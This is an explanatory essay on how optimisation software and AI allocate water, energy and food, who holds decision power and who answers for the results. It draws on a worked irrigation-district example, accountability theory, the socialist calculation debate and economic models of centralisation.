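# AI-run supply chains for energy, water and food: who holds the power to decide, and who answers for the results

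## How software allocates a resource, and what accountability requires

An allocation system is a procedure, automated or not, that decides who receives how much of a scarce resource. Examples include auctions, waiting lists and wartime rationing. Software now does much of the allocation of electricity, water and food. Grid operators use a calculation called economic dispatch to set each power plant's output so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost. Water agencies test delivery plans on computer models of whole river basins, and food companies use programs to forecast sales and place orders. The quantities can be very large. In December 2025 the California Department of Water Resources, in *DWR Announces Initial State Water Project Allocation for 2026*, offered 10 percent of requested supplies to the 29 public agencies that draw on its State Water Project, which supplies 27 million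 people and 750,000 acres of farmland.

Software that allocates energy, water or food raises the questions of whether it moves decisions into fewer hands and who answers for the result when people suffer a shortage that nobody chose to impose on them. Both questions are hard to discuss without some terms from mathematics and public administration, and one small example can introduce most of them.

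### A district with 100 units of water

Imagine an irrigation district that has 100 units of water to share. An orchard gains $4 from each unit and can use up to 80. Rice fields gain $2 a unit, up to 60, and a village gains $1 a unit, up to 30. The district's board asks a program to make the total gain as large as possible. Writing o, r and v for the units that go to orchard, rice and village, the problem is:

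maximise 4o + 2r + v

subject to o + r + v ≤ 100, with o between 0 and 80, r between 0 and 60, and v between 0 and 30.

The first line is the objective function, the quantity an automated system must maximize or minimize. The limits below it are constraints. With a single shared resource, the problem can be solved by hand by serving the highest-value use first and moving down the list until the water runs out. The orchard gets 80 units, rice gets the remaining 20, and the village gets none, for a total value of $360. No board member proposed leaving the village without water. The result followed from the objective and the lack of a constraint reserving water for the village. If the board adds the constraint v ≥ 30, the village gets 30 units, the orchard gets the other 70, and rice gets none.

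| Instruction to the program | Orchard | Rice | Village | Total value | Shadow price of water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total value | 80 | 20 | 0 | $360 | $2 |
| Largest total value, village guaranteed 30 | 70 | 0 | 30 | $310 | $4 |

The shadow price in the last column is the amount by which the best attainable value would change if a constraint moved by one unit. Brown University's *Lecture 10* (2022) compares it to a derivative. Under the first instruction, a 101st unit of water would go to rice and add $2. Under the second, it would go to the orchard, which still has room for ten more units, and add $4.

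The guarantee also has a shadow price. Cutting it from 30 units to 29 would cost the village $1 and earn the orchard $4, a net gain of $3. The first 20 guaranteed units cost only $1 each because they displace rice rather than fruit. Twenty units at $1 and ten at $3 make up the $50 difference between the two totals. These prices hold only over a certain range of supply, and that range can be informative. For example, without the guarantee, the village would receive no water until the district's supply passed 140 units.

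### Where the objective comes from

The board can calculate that the guarantee costs $50, but arithmetic can't settle whether that is too much to pay. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) argue that anyone who specifies an objective makes a value judgement, and that a decision does not become legitimate because an optimiser produced it. For example, if the village's $1 stands for what households pay on their water bills, the objective ranks drinking water below irrigated fruit because households pay less than fruit buyers do. Laufer and colleagues also point out that optimisation assumes the decision-maker has a certain set of options, and so leaves out who is in control and whether they should be.

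The board could instead protect the village by giving its water a weight in the objective, but that protection would depend on prices. With a weight between $2 and $4 a unit, the village ranks above rice but below the orchard and gets 20 units. It gets all 30 only if the weight is above $4. If fruit prices then rose and the orchard's gain reached $6 a unit, a village weighted at $5 would drop back to 20 units, whereas a guaranteed minimum would not change. Laufer and colleagues call limits like this minimum, which secure a baseline ethical or social standard, values-driven constraints.

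Real water models contain many more of the same choices. CalSim 3, which the California Department of Water Resources' *CalSim 3* page describes as a planning model, simulates the State Water Project and its federal counterpart in the Central Valley but does not operate them. According to Central Valley Modeling's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each priority has a weight in the objective function, and some of the highest weights, around 5,000, go to regulatory requirements; modellers set the weights through expert opinion, engineering judgement and trial and error. In *Deriving Unit Cost Coefficients for Linear Programming-Driven Priority-Based Simulations*, a dissertation that used a Central Valley model as a test case, Ferreira writes that such weights in effect "define the operating policy and strategy", and that the usual way of setting them is "more art than science".

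The technical chapters of her dissertation show how easily weights can send water to the wrong user. Suppose a village upstream has the highest weight on a river, 5, while a minimum flow for fish and a farm further down each have 3. A unit of water left in the river serves the fish and then the farm, so it scores 6 against the village's 5, and the village loses although it ranks first. A rule that Israel and Lund proposed in 1999, and that Ferreira tests and extends, prevents this by requiring a senior user's weight to exceed the combined weights of all junior users along any path the water could take. The ranking itself still has to come from outside the mathematics. Western American water law ranks many users by the age of their claims, but recreation and environmental flows often fall outside that order, so the modeller has to assign their weights. Ferreira adds that when nobody can explain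 a weight, people find it easier to tinker with it, which deepens suspicion among rival users.

A board need not foresee all this. Koopmans (1975) remarked in his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, that most decision-makers will first want to know what an objective function will make them do. Before any gate moved, a trial run that returned 80, 20 and 0 would show the board that one village would get no water. If the board then let the plan stand, it could hardly say that nobody had chosen that result. Agencies do set minimum allocations. In the drought of 2021–22, California's first allocation covered only critical health and safety needs. *December Storms Allow for Modest Increase in Planned State Water Project Deliveries* (California Department of Water Resources, 2022) reported a rise to 15 percent of requests after rain.

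### Rules, forecasts and agents

The program in the example optimises by fixed rules, and people wrote down its objective and every limit. A machine-learning program instead derives its rule from past data. A district might use one to predict each user's need, and the predictions would then supply the figures of 80, 60 and 30. If the village used little water in earlier years because its taps often ran dry, the model may underestimate its need, and the next plan will then repeat the old shortage, even though no line of code states that aim. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) call such objectives implicit, meaning that an observer has to deduce them from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions, and note that they may arise from the training data.

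AI agents also act. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines them as software systems that contain one or more AI models, operate within an environment and take actions in it. An agent working for the district might detect that a reservoir is falling, find a seller in the next valley and order 15 units before any official had seen the price.

The EU's AI Act applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, but it is unclear how far this covers optimisation software. The European Commission's guidelines exclude systems for improving mathematical optimisation from the definition, yet list optimisation methods among the techniques of AI. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, points to a similar inconsistency. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so the boundary may shift. The label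 matters little for the village, because a linear program simple enough to solve by hand, and quite possibly outside the Act, left it without water.

Whatever produces the plan, the district must also settle what happens to it next. The program might print a recommendation for a manager who opens the gates by hand, or it might send the numbers straight to motorised gates. Engineers have long graded the ground between advice and automatic execution; *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the habit to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment. Feng and colleagues use five levels, which they name after the role left to the user:

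- An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares the planning and can take over any task.
- A consultant gives feedback to an agent that leads, and may have no means of taking control directly.
- An approver steps in only where the agent needs consent.
- An observer monitors.

Feng and colleagues' central argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A designer can require a very capable agent to ask before each step, or let a crude program run unattended for months. A district whose gates move without review therefore cannot attribute this to the sophistication of its software. However, the scale is incomplete for public allocation because they define the user as whoever issues the request, which leaves out the villagers, who requested nothing. The user may also be another AI agent, so even having a user in the role of approver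 does not guarantee human approval.

### Decision power, ownership and market share

A decision right is the recognised power to settle a question, such as what to plant or which battery to discharge. Decision power becomes concentrated when fewer people or organisations hold these rights, in law or in practice, and this can happen even if ownership does not change. Suppose 200 farms in the district own their land, pumps and water entitlements, and all subscribe to one orchestration platform, which is software that lets a single operator coordinate the equipment, orders or stocks of many separate owners. The operator's schedule now determines when each pump runs, although ownership is as dispersed as before and no farm sells a larger share of the rice crop. A competition authority might notice the platform's share of the market for farm software, but it could not tell from that figure whether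 farmers follow the schedule. Ownership can also be more concentrated than decision power, as when a landlord owns half the district but lets the tenants decide what to grow.

Better calculation also does not require a centre that issues orders. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich described shadow prices in 1939 under the name "resolving multipliers", and Koopmans also credits him with the idea that they can guide decisions made in separate departments or organisations. Without the village's guarantee, the district could send every user a quota, or announce a price of $2 a unit and let users choose. At that price the orchard buys its full 80 units and the village buys none. The rice growers break even on each unit, so the price alone does not make them stop at 20, and someone must still set the amount they receive. Both methods use the same arithmetic, but setting a price instead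 of quotas moves the decision about how much the orchard uses from the district to the orchard's owner.

### Answering for the result

The most widely used definition of accountability in writing on algorithms comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend what it did to the forum, which may question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. Consequences range from fines to a minister's resignation or a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish and works through parliament. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, even if none follow, because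 without it the actor is only supplying information.

Bovens's definition of accountability is deliberately narrow. A district that publishes its objective function is transparent, but no particular body has to examine what it publishes. A district that invites villagers to a workshop before it fixes the weights has consulted them, but accountability comes after a decision. Bovens also separates accountability from control, which includes orders, budgets and other ways of steering conduct that involve no explanation to anyone.

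*LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models, expands the relation to five required elements: actor, forum, standards, process and implications. Because no minimum supply had been set, a forum that questioned the board about the first plan could establish that the village received nothing, but it would have no agreed standard for calling this a failure.

A program is poorly suited to being held accountable. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, observes that in too many cases people cannot question today's AI or discuss its conduct with it, let alone sanction it. A language model can produce an explanation on request, which partly answers the first complaint, but it is hard to see how a fine could affect a linear program. Bovens treats the accountable actor as a person or an organisation. He recognises that so many people may contribute to a policy that outsiders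 cannot tell who did what, the "problem of many hands", and notes that courts often address this by holding the organisation as a whole to account. A separate dispute is whether that is enough to resolve a responsibility gap, in which someone ought to be responsible for a harm but nobody meets the usual conditions of knowledge and control. Affected people can also demand answers on their own initiative, though *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) warns that those in charge may deflect or refuse the demand.

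An arrangement can be accountable without being democratic. A company answers to its shareholders, and a platform may answer to the farms that pay for it. Bovens assesses democratic accountability through the chain of delegation, in which each principal transfers decisions to an agent but keeps some power to instruct, check or dismiss that agent. Voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants and more or less independent agencies. Each agent accounts to its principal, and citizens pass the final judgement at elections. An arrangement does better on this test the more elected bodies can monitor what the executive does and induce it to change course. Bovens adds a constitutional test, which is whether accountability checks the concentration and abuse of power. The two tests can give different results. A court that strikes down an allocation,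 for example, may curb an abuse of power while overruling an elected legislature.

South African law ties a floor like the village's to this chain. The *National Water Act* (1998) requires a minister to determine a Reserve for significant water resources, part of which covers water for drinking, food preparation and personal hygiene. The minister must publish the proposed Reserve, allow at least 60 days for written comments and consider them all. Once determined, the Reserve binds every state body that acts under the law, and the Department of Water and Sanitation says it has "priority of use by right". Under Bovens's definition, the comment period is participation, and accountability starts when parliament or a court calls on the minister to defend the amount reserved.

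Any allocation system raises three questions: who set the objective, who can override the output, and who must answer for the result. In the water district, the board set the objective, though an engineer who chose the weights by trial and error would also have shaped it. The manager can override the output if the gates wait for her approval and she has the time and information to spot what is wrong with the plan. Who must answer for the result depends on whether some forum has the standing to demand an explanation and a standard for judging it. These roles may fall to different people. A software vendor abroad could set the objective and a contractor could control the override, while the elected board had to answer to the villagers at the next meeting with little power over either.

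## Economic theory: when better computing moves decisions to the centre

The irrigation district's board had figures for what each user gained from a unit of water before it ran the program. Economists have argued for a century about whether a central authority could collect such figures for a whole economy. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024) trace this argument, known as the socialist calculation debate, from its start in 1920 and consider it still relevant. If decisions stayed dispersed because no centre could gather or process enough knowledge, advances in AI should let a centre make more of them. That centre could as easily be a company as a state.

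### The calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He granted that a socialist government might know exactly which goods its people needed most, but argued that it could not calculate how best to produce them. The state would own all the iron, coal, machinery and other means of production, so nobody would trade them and they would have no price. A planner choosing between two railway routes would have tonnes of iron and hours of labour to compare, but no common unit for adding them up. Mises conceded that an economy in which nothing ever changed could manage without such calculation. He also admitted that money leaves things out even in a market economy. The accounts of a waterworks, for example, do not include the beauty of the waterfall it spoils, but he thought people could weigh beauty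 directly.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied to Mises that planners could find the missing prices by trial and error. In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936), he proposed a central planning board that would set a price for each input and tell the managers of state enterprises to minimize their costs at those prices. The board would raise an input's price when demand exceeded supply and lower it when supply exceeded demand. The irrigation district could use the same method. At $1.50 a unit, the orchard and the rice growers would ask for 140 units, more than the district has. At $3, only the orchard would buy, leaving 20 units unsold. The price would settle at about $2, the shadow price of water in the plan without a guarantee for the village.

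Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the difficulty arises before any calculation begins, because the data a planner needs are never "given" to a single mind. Much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as an idle machine, a ship about to sail half empty or a surplus stock that could fill a gap. This knowledge changes from day to day, and statistics cannot convey it because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location or quality. With a price system, nobody has to collect it in one place. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and users economise, and hardly any of them need to know why.

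Hayek argued that whether central or dispersed planning is more efficient depends mainly on which makes fuller use of existing knowledge, so he did not treat the superiority of dispersed planning as a matter of logic. He allowed that well-chosen experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge. Technology could therefore change which arrangement is more efficient.

Lange believed that computers had answered Hayek's objection to central planning. In *The Computer and the Market*, written nearly thirty years after his first reply to Hayek, he said his answer would now be "so what's the trouble?" He argued that a computer could solve the planners' equations in less than a second, and that the market was a computing device from before the electronic age. He still saw a use for markets, because some problems were too complex for any computer and because actual sales would have to confirm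 any forecast of what consumers wanted.

Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, worked out how long a detailed calculation would take. Their proposed plan counts costs in hours of labour. The labour content of a loaf is the baker's time plus the labour content of the flour, the fuel and everything else that goes into it. Each of those has inputs of its own, so the planner has one equation per product and must solve them all together:

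v = l + Av, and therefore v = (I − A)⁻¹ l

Here v lists the labour content of every product, l lists the direct labour, A records how much of each product is needed to make one unit of every other, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of 1. The same inverse matrix also shows how much of each product the economy must make to end up with a given list of final goods.

Cottrell and Cockshott used an estimate that the Soviet economy had 10 million products. The textbook method of inverting a matrix needs about n³ steps for n products, which would have taken a fast commercial computer of the mid-1980s about 1.5 million years. Repeated approximation cuts this to about three years. But most products have few direct inputs, perhaps 100 out of the 10 million, so most entries in the matrix are zero, and a program that skips them needs only 17 minutes.

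This result answers the objection that the calculations would take too long. The Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko joked, according to the foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, that with the help of computers a fully balanced plan for next year would be ready in 30,000 years. But the 17 minutes exclude the time needed to gather data for the matrix, as Cottrell and Cockshott acknowledge. They suggest collecting the data through a national network of cheap computers, with a spreadsheet running in every enterprise. Chile had tried to link its state factories to a central computer in the early 1970s, in Project Cybersyn, and researchers have since compared simulated planners with simulated markets. Neither a network nor a faster algorithm fully meets Hayek's objection, because a spreadsheet contains only what a manager has thought to enter.

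The calculation also starts after the main political choices have been made. Cockshott's own planning algorithm, in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, takes the plan's targets as given and assumes that the authorities hold effective property rights over all means of production. In the irrigation district, somebody would already have decided how much water the village should get and taken possession of every pump.

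### A headquarters and two managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, recast the old debate as a question about who should own what. They ask whether "transformative AI", meaning systems that could do all the cognitive work humans can, would make central ownership more efficient. They start from the property rights theory of the firm, in which ownership matters because contracts are incomplete. No contract can foresee every event, so people have to make some efforts without any promise of payment. For example, a farmer may spend a winter learning how her soil holds water, but she could hardly prove to a court how hard she had studied.

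Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model has a headquarters and two local managers. They suggest a café chain with two branches, but the model also fits a canal company and two farms with a pump each. The three parties first agree who will own the pumps. Each then puts in effort, and each extra hour is harder than the last. Finally, they produce and divide the gain, knowing what each could have achieved without the others. Because nobody keeps the full return on their own effort, everybody does too little. The better ownership arrangement is the one that leads them to do more.

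Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the gain by the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over every order in which the parties could have joined the group. Three parties can join in six orders. The farmer comes last in two of these and second, after the company, in one. In the other three, she works alone, either because she comes first or because only the other manager has joined, and the model does not let the two managers cooperate without the company. Her reward for extra effort is therefore 1/3 of what the effort adds to the full group, plus 1/6 of what it adds when she works with the company alone, plus 1/2 of what it adds when she works by herself.

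The comparison then depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which the farmer's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both pumps instead of one. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of her effort's value that she could get without headquarters. Suppose an extra hour of study is worth $12 when she and the company work together using only her pump. It is worth $12λ if the company can also use her neighbour's pump, and $12α if she works alone.

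If the company owns both pumps, the farmer has nothing to work with on her own, and her reward is one sixth of $12λ, or $2λ. If she owns her pump, she gets one sixth of $12 plus half of $12α, or $2 + $6α. (The full group's term is the same in both cases and drops out.) Company ownership gives her the stronger incentive when 2λ is greater than 2 + 6α, that is, when

λ > 1 + 3α

Owning the pumps never weakens the company's own incentive, so central ownership produces the larger total above this threshold. When α is 0.2, coordination has to make effort more than 1.6 times as valuable, and when α is 0.5, more than 2.5 times. If the farmer can achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough.

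The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership can still be more efficient below the threshold if headquarters' own effort is valuable enough, for instance because the canal company is designing a forecasting system that both farms will use. So if λ is 1.4 and the threshold is 1.6, it does not follow that the farmers should keep their pumps.

### Knowledge that cannot leave the farm

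So far the model does not include Hayek's objection. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add it by giving each manager a second asset, local knowledge, without which the pump is useless. They first assume that this knowledge is inalienable, meaning that only the manager can own it.

The coordination gain then disappears from the farmer's bargain with the company. The company may own the neighbour's pump, but nobody knows how to run it unless the neighbour cooperates. Under company ownership, the farmer now gets $2 for her extra hour, compared with $3.20 if she owns her pump and α is 0.2. The company's incentive is the same either way. Local ownership is therefore more efficient however large λ is, which is Hayek's conclusion expressed in terms of property rights.

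The result reverses again if AI can turn the farmer's knowledge into data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways this happens: software digitises existing records, observes experts at work to learn skills that are hard to put into words, and finds patterns that no person could have listed. Their example from food retailing is a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream, which a local shopkeeper might once have known best and which Walmart's analysts can now infer from sales data. Once the farmer's knowledge can be transferred, headquarters can own it together with the pump, and the threshold of 1 + 3α applies as before.

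How far AI has met Hayek's objection depends on what the data contain. In a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that Hayek was concerned with the creation of information as much as its use, and that even an all-powerful language model could not handle knowledge that by its nature never enters the statistics. Sensors weaken this argument where the relevant facts are physical, such as soil moisture or the charge in a battery. They help less with facts that someone still has to discover by trial, such as whether a new rice variety would suit the lowest field.

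### How many sites headquarters can handle

A headquarters may have access to all the relevant knowledge and still be unable to use it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to N identical managers and a headquarters that can process only K of their sites in time. Central ownership is then more efficient if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With two sites and the capacity for both, this is the earlier condition. The table gives the thresholds for ten sites.

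| Sites headquarters can process, out of 10 | Threshold for λ when α = 0.2 | Threshold for λ when α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.22 | 8.06 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.61 |

In this example, doubling capacity from five sites to ten halves the threshold. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K, since models can read more material at once, respond faster and look up facts in large databases. Adding sites raises the threshold if capacity does not keep up. With K still at 5 and α at 0.2, a network of 20 sites would need a λ of almost 4.9.

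These figures rest on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that λ is the same whether headquarters coordinates two sites or all ten, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves call quite strong. The second is that a site headquarters owns but cannot process adds nothing when only its manager and headquarters work together. Such a site might instead lose the coordination gain but keep its ordinary value. In that case, the same algebra puts the threshold for five sites at about 1.49 instead of 2.49, so headquarters would need much less computing power before central ownership became the better choice.

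### A larger total, and who receives it

All these thresholds concern efficiency, meaning the size of the total. The total and each party's share of it can change very differently, as a simpler case shows. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a wholesaler who needs a local retailer's knowledge of customers. Each controls something essential, so they split the revenue equally. Then new technology gives the wholesaler the retailer's knowledge, so the wholesaler can hire the labour it needs at cost instead of splitting the revenue.

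Total surplus, which is revenue minus the cost of effort, rises by a third, from 3/16 to 1/4. With the figures scaled so that the surplus starts at $6, it rises to $8. The wholesaler's share rises from $3 to $8 without it having to buy the shop, and the retailer's falls from $3 to nothing. The retailer still takes in $4 but works twice as hard, which raises the cost of its effort from $1 to $4.

An efficient arrangement may also harm people who have no part in the bargain. The surplus in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model belongs to headquarters and the managers. The model leaves out a village downstream with no pump and nothing to invest, so a schedule that left the village dry could still count as efficient. Acemoglu offers a much graver case from history. In his account, Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible, so the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s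 was not the result of miscalculation.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write that the political problem depends less on centralisation itself than on whether those who hold power are accountable, and they do not claim that efficiency resolves it. They expect economic centralisation to contribute to political power through lobbying and control of the information that citizens see. They also worry that people who make fewer decisions will have less reason to invest in education.

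### Evidence from cookies and supermarkets

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's clearest evidence comes from food retailing. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies ran an expert system, a program of hand-written rules, from its headquarters. The system used forecasts of customer traffic to set when each shop should mix dough and bake, which varieties to promote, when to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said in 1987 that the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

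Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and in 1991 it launched a system that generated replenishment orders for each store and shared sales data with suppliers. Category managers at headquarters decided which items each store would stock and in what quantities. In both companies, the right to make a decision moved from the shop to the centre. Ownership did not change in either case, so both fit the model's prediction about managerial autonomy better than its analysis of who should own the assets.

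The broader statistics measure market share, not decision rights. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of US retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017, and that the four largest retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. A shift in market share can also move decisions. Brynjolfsson and Benzell describe the town of Independence, Iowa, where Walmart sold $10 million of goods in 1985, its first full year there, while the town's total retail sales grew by only $2.1 million. A dozen local businesses closed over the next four years, and people elsewhere presumably took over the stocking decisions their owners used to make.

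The role of computing is also hard to isolate. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research in which firms that invest more in information technology grow larger and industries become more concentrated. But chains may also grow because they buy in bulk or because investors are acquiring small firms, a trend Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report. All this evidence concerns satellites, databases and rules that people wrote, not AI that can do any cognitive work. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that past trends need not predict the effects of more powerful systems, and they leave the most direct test, whether firms that adopt AI then centralise their decisions, to future research. In their September 2025 draft they wrote that AI "shifts" the best place for control, but in the published abstract they wrote, a little more cautiously, that it "can shift" it.

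### Forces in the other direction

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a formal reply to the paper, the economist Avi Goldfarb accepts that AI could centralise decisions but sees no reason why knowledge should flow only towards the centre. He points out that a franchise's headquarters often holds the knowledge that is hard to write down, such as how to market a product or manage a supply chain, while a manual already sets out much of what the branches do. If AI makes headquarters' skills available to everyone, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without a parent company. In the model, this would raise her α, and an increase from 0.2 to 0.5 would lift the two-manager threshold from 1.6 to 2.5.

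Brynjolfsson and Hitzig briefly acknowledge this possibility, but add that where sites depend heavily on one another, the gain from coordination will still favour the centre. This dependence varies across energy, water and food. A bakery with good software has little need to coordinate with a bakery in another town, but two farms on the same canal need to coordinate however good their forecasts are, because water that one takes is not available to the other. Goldfarb's argument is therefore stronger for restaurants and shops than for canals and power grids.

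Goldfarb also expects AI to spread widely. More than 90 percent of large American establishments used the internet for basic services by 2000, and 40 percent of US adults under 65 used generative AI by late 2024. He notes that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason why transformative AI should spread less, though his own forecast depends on competition among developers and on regulation. But a headquarters has more than access to a model. A farmer who rents the same AI as the canal company may still lack the readings from her neighbours' fields. Acemoglu worries that AI developers may become the centre if a large share of humanity gets its information from the same model.

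Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several limits to their argument. Some knowledge may be hard to codify, including knowledge of rare situations with little data and skills that depend on touch or on reading faces. Even an economy run entirely by AI would need local decisions where signals take too long to travel or connections fail, and machines, like people, could not write a contract that covers every contingency. Turbulent periods may favour whoever can react on the spot. Competition law, professional licensing, data rules and a preference for a human judge or pilot can also keep decisions dispersed.

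Hitzig and Brynjolfsson regard most of these limits as temporary or partial. In their slides for a workshop on transformative AI (2025), they answer the point about codification with "Yes – but fights the premise of the workshop!" The slides list OpenAI among Hitzig's affiliations. Their answer is a fair defence of the model, which is meant to show what would follow if AI could do all cognitive work. But a water agency deciding what to automate next year cannot assume that AI can do all this work, so it has to find out whether its own software copes with a broken sensor or a once-in-fifty-years drought.

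### Platforms that direct equipment they do not own

The model assumes that headquarters either owns the pumps or does not, which leaves out an orchestration platform, where the farms keep their pumps but the operator decides when they run. Hayek called the delegation of planning to organised industries, "in other words, monopoly", a halfway house between central planning and competition that few people like when they see it. A platform with no serious rival could come close to that. Goldfarb is more hopeful about platforms, citing Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which provide logistics, payments and analytics to millions of small sellers who still make the business decisions. But unlike a Shopify seller, who chooses what to sell and at what price, a farm that hands over its pumping schedule no longer decides when to pump.

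The model can still help with such cases because ownership in it determines who can withdraw a pump if the parties fall out. It does not determine who schedules the pump on an ordinary day, since the same efforts produce the same output whoever owns the equipment, as long as all three parties cooperate. If both farms join a platform and either can leave at a week's notice with a working pump and its own records, the algebra is that of local ownership, even though the operator makes every daily decision. It becomes that of central ownership if the contract runs for ten years and the pumps respond only to the operator's server. Both farmers still hold the title to their equipment, but one who quarrels with the operator has nothing to work with, while the operator still controls her neighbour's pump.

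The model also treats α as a fixed feature of the business, but it may change on a platform. After five seasons of following the operator's schedule, a farmer may have forgotten how to draw up her own, and the only good records of her soil may be on the operator's computers. If her α fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the two-manager threshold would fall from 2.5 to 1.6. A coordination gain of 2 would then be large enough to guarantee that central ownership was more efficient, which it wasn't before. Anyone who measured efficiency then would find a good case for centralisation, and could easily miss that the platform had helped to create it.

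The terms on which a farm can leave therefore affect efficiency as well as fairness. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention rules on data portability and interoperability as a way to let decentralised competitors into a market. In their model, such rules would also let a farmer keep more of her α, and with it more of her bargaining power, because she could take her records to another operator or use them to run the farm herself.

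## Political theory: may a democracy hand allocation to a machine?

A farmer who dislikes a platform's terms may be able to take her records elsewhere, but the village in the irrigation district cannot leave the authority that decides how much water it gets. Telling the villagers that a plan is efficient does not give them a reason to obey it. The plan also needs legitimacy, which *The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) describes as the property a coercive public procedure must have to exercise authority over people rightfully.

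Some theorists judge a procedure only by its results, others only by how it treats people. Danaher counts both. If only results mattered, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever that made its verdicts more accurate, and if only procedure mattered, a process that respected everyone would be legitimate even when it clearly led to a bad decision. Suppose a program in the district gives the village its 30 units every year through a calculation that nobody can follow. A theorist who looks only at results will see nothing wrong, while one who looks at procedure may see a serious failing. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often invoke legitimacy without engaging with this philosophy.

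### Delegating to a program

Legislatures routinely hand decisions to regulatory agencies and central banks that nobody elected. Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, argue that American constitutional law would let Congress go further and authorise an agency to decide by machine learning. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Congress may delegate power to an agency if the law supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it.
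2. Courts have accepted principles as vague as acting in the "public interest".
3. A machine-learning system cannot work without an objective function, which states a goal more precisely than that.
4. Officials specify the system, and they can reject its output, alter it or "pull the plug".
5. Congress can therefore authorise such a system without giving away more power than the Constitution allows.

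One obstacle is the Supreme Court's hostility to delegation outside government. In 1936 it called a grant of lawmaking power to private parties "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". A machine might seem even further from an elected legislature. Coglianese and Lehr reply that delegating to private parties is objectionable because they have interests of their own, whereas a program optimises whatever objective authorised officials give it. They compare such a program to a thermometer that food inspectors use to find the best temperature for storing fish. They also cite a case in which a court let the Federal Communications Commission rely on a private company's measurements of radio audiences.

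The comparison with measuring instruments is weaker than it looks, because an allocation system decides which users go short. A thermometer only reports a temperature, and an inspector still decides what to do about the fish. In the radio case the court stressed that the Commission remained the "sole arbiter" of the public interest, but Coglianese and Lehr would also allow a system that picks a rule from a list and issues it immediately. They argue that officials wrote the list and the objective, so the system only carries out a choice that officials have already made. They concede that people cannot monitor a very fast system in real time and may only be able to correct it afterwards, but that would be too late for a village whose water went to the orchard overnight.

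### Whether setting the objective is enough

Suppose a legislature orders every irrigation district to meet household needs first and then support farming. Two engineers could obey this law and produce very different plans. Both would reserve 30 units of water for the village. One might then maximise the value of the remaining 70 units by giving them all to the orchard and none to the rice growers. The other might divide them in proportion to what each farm can use, giving the orchard 40 and the rice growers 30. The total value would be $310 under the first plan and $250 under the second. Both objective functions are precise, but the legislature did not choose between them, so a rice grower who lost her crop could fairly say that an engineer had decided her case.

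The legal scholars David Barron and Elena Kagan proposed that courts defer less to interpretations made by lower-level agency officials. In a note, Coglianese and Lehr suggest that courts following this approach might look harder at a system whose objective only junior staff had specified. That scrutiny would help the rice grower if she could find out who specified the objective.

An agreed goal also needs a measure. The board might care about livelihoods but measure crop revenue instead, because the figures are already in the tax records. If the orchard replaced its pickers with machines, revenue could rise while wages in the district fell, and the program would keep sending the orchard water. Nobody would have changed the objective, but it would no longer match what the board wanted. A yearly review might catch this if somebody were required to compare revenue with wages.

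Some trade-offs appear only when conditions change. With 100 units to share, guaranteeing the village 30 costs the district $50 in lost value. If drought cut the supply to 80 units, the orchard could use all of it, and the same guarantee would cost $90. A board that voted to accept the $50 loss has not necessarily agreed to the $90 one. A trial run could have revealed the second figure, but only if someone had thought to test a supply of 80. Human officials face surprises too, but they can go back to the board, whereas a program will keep applying the old instruction unless someone has specified when it should stop.

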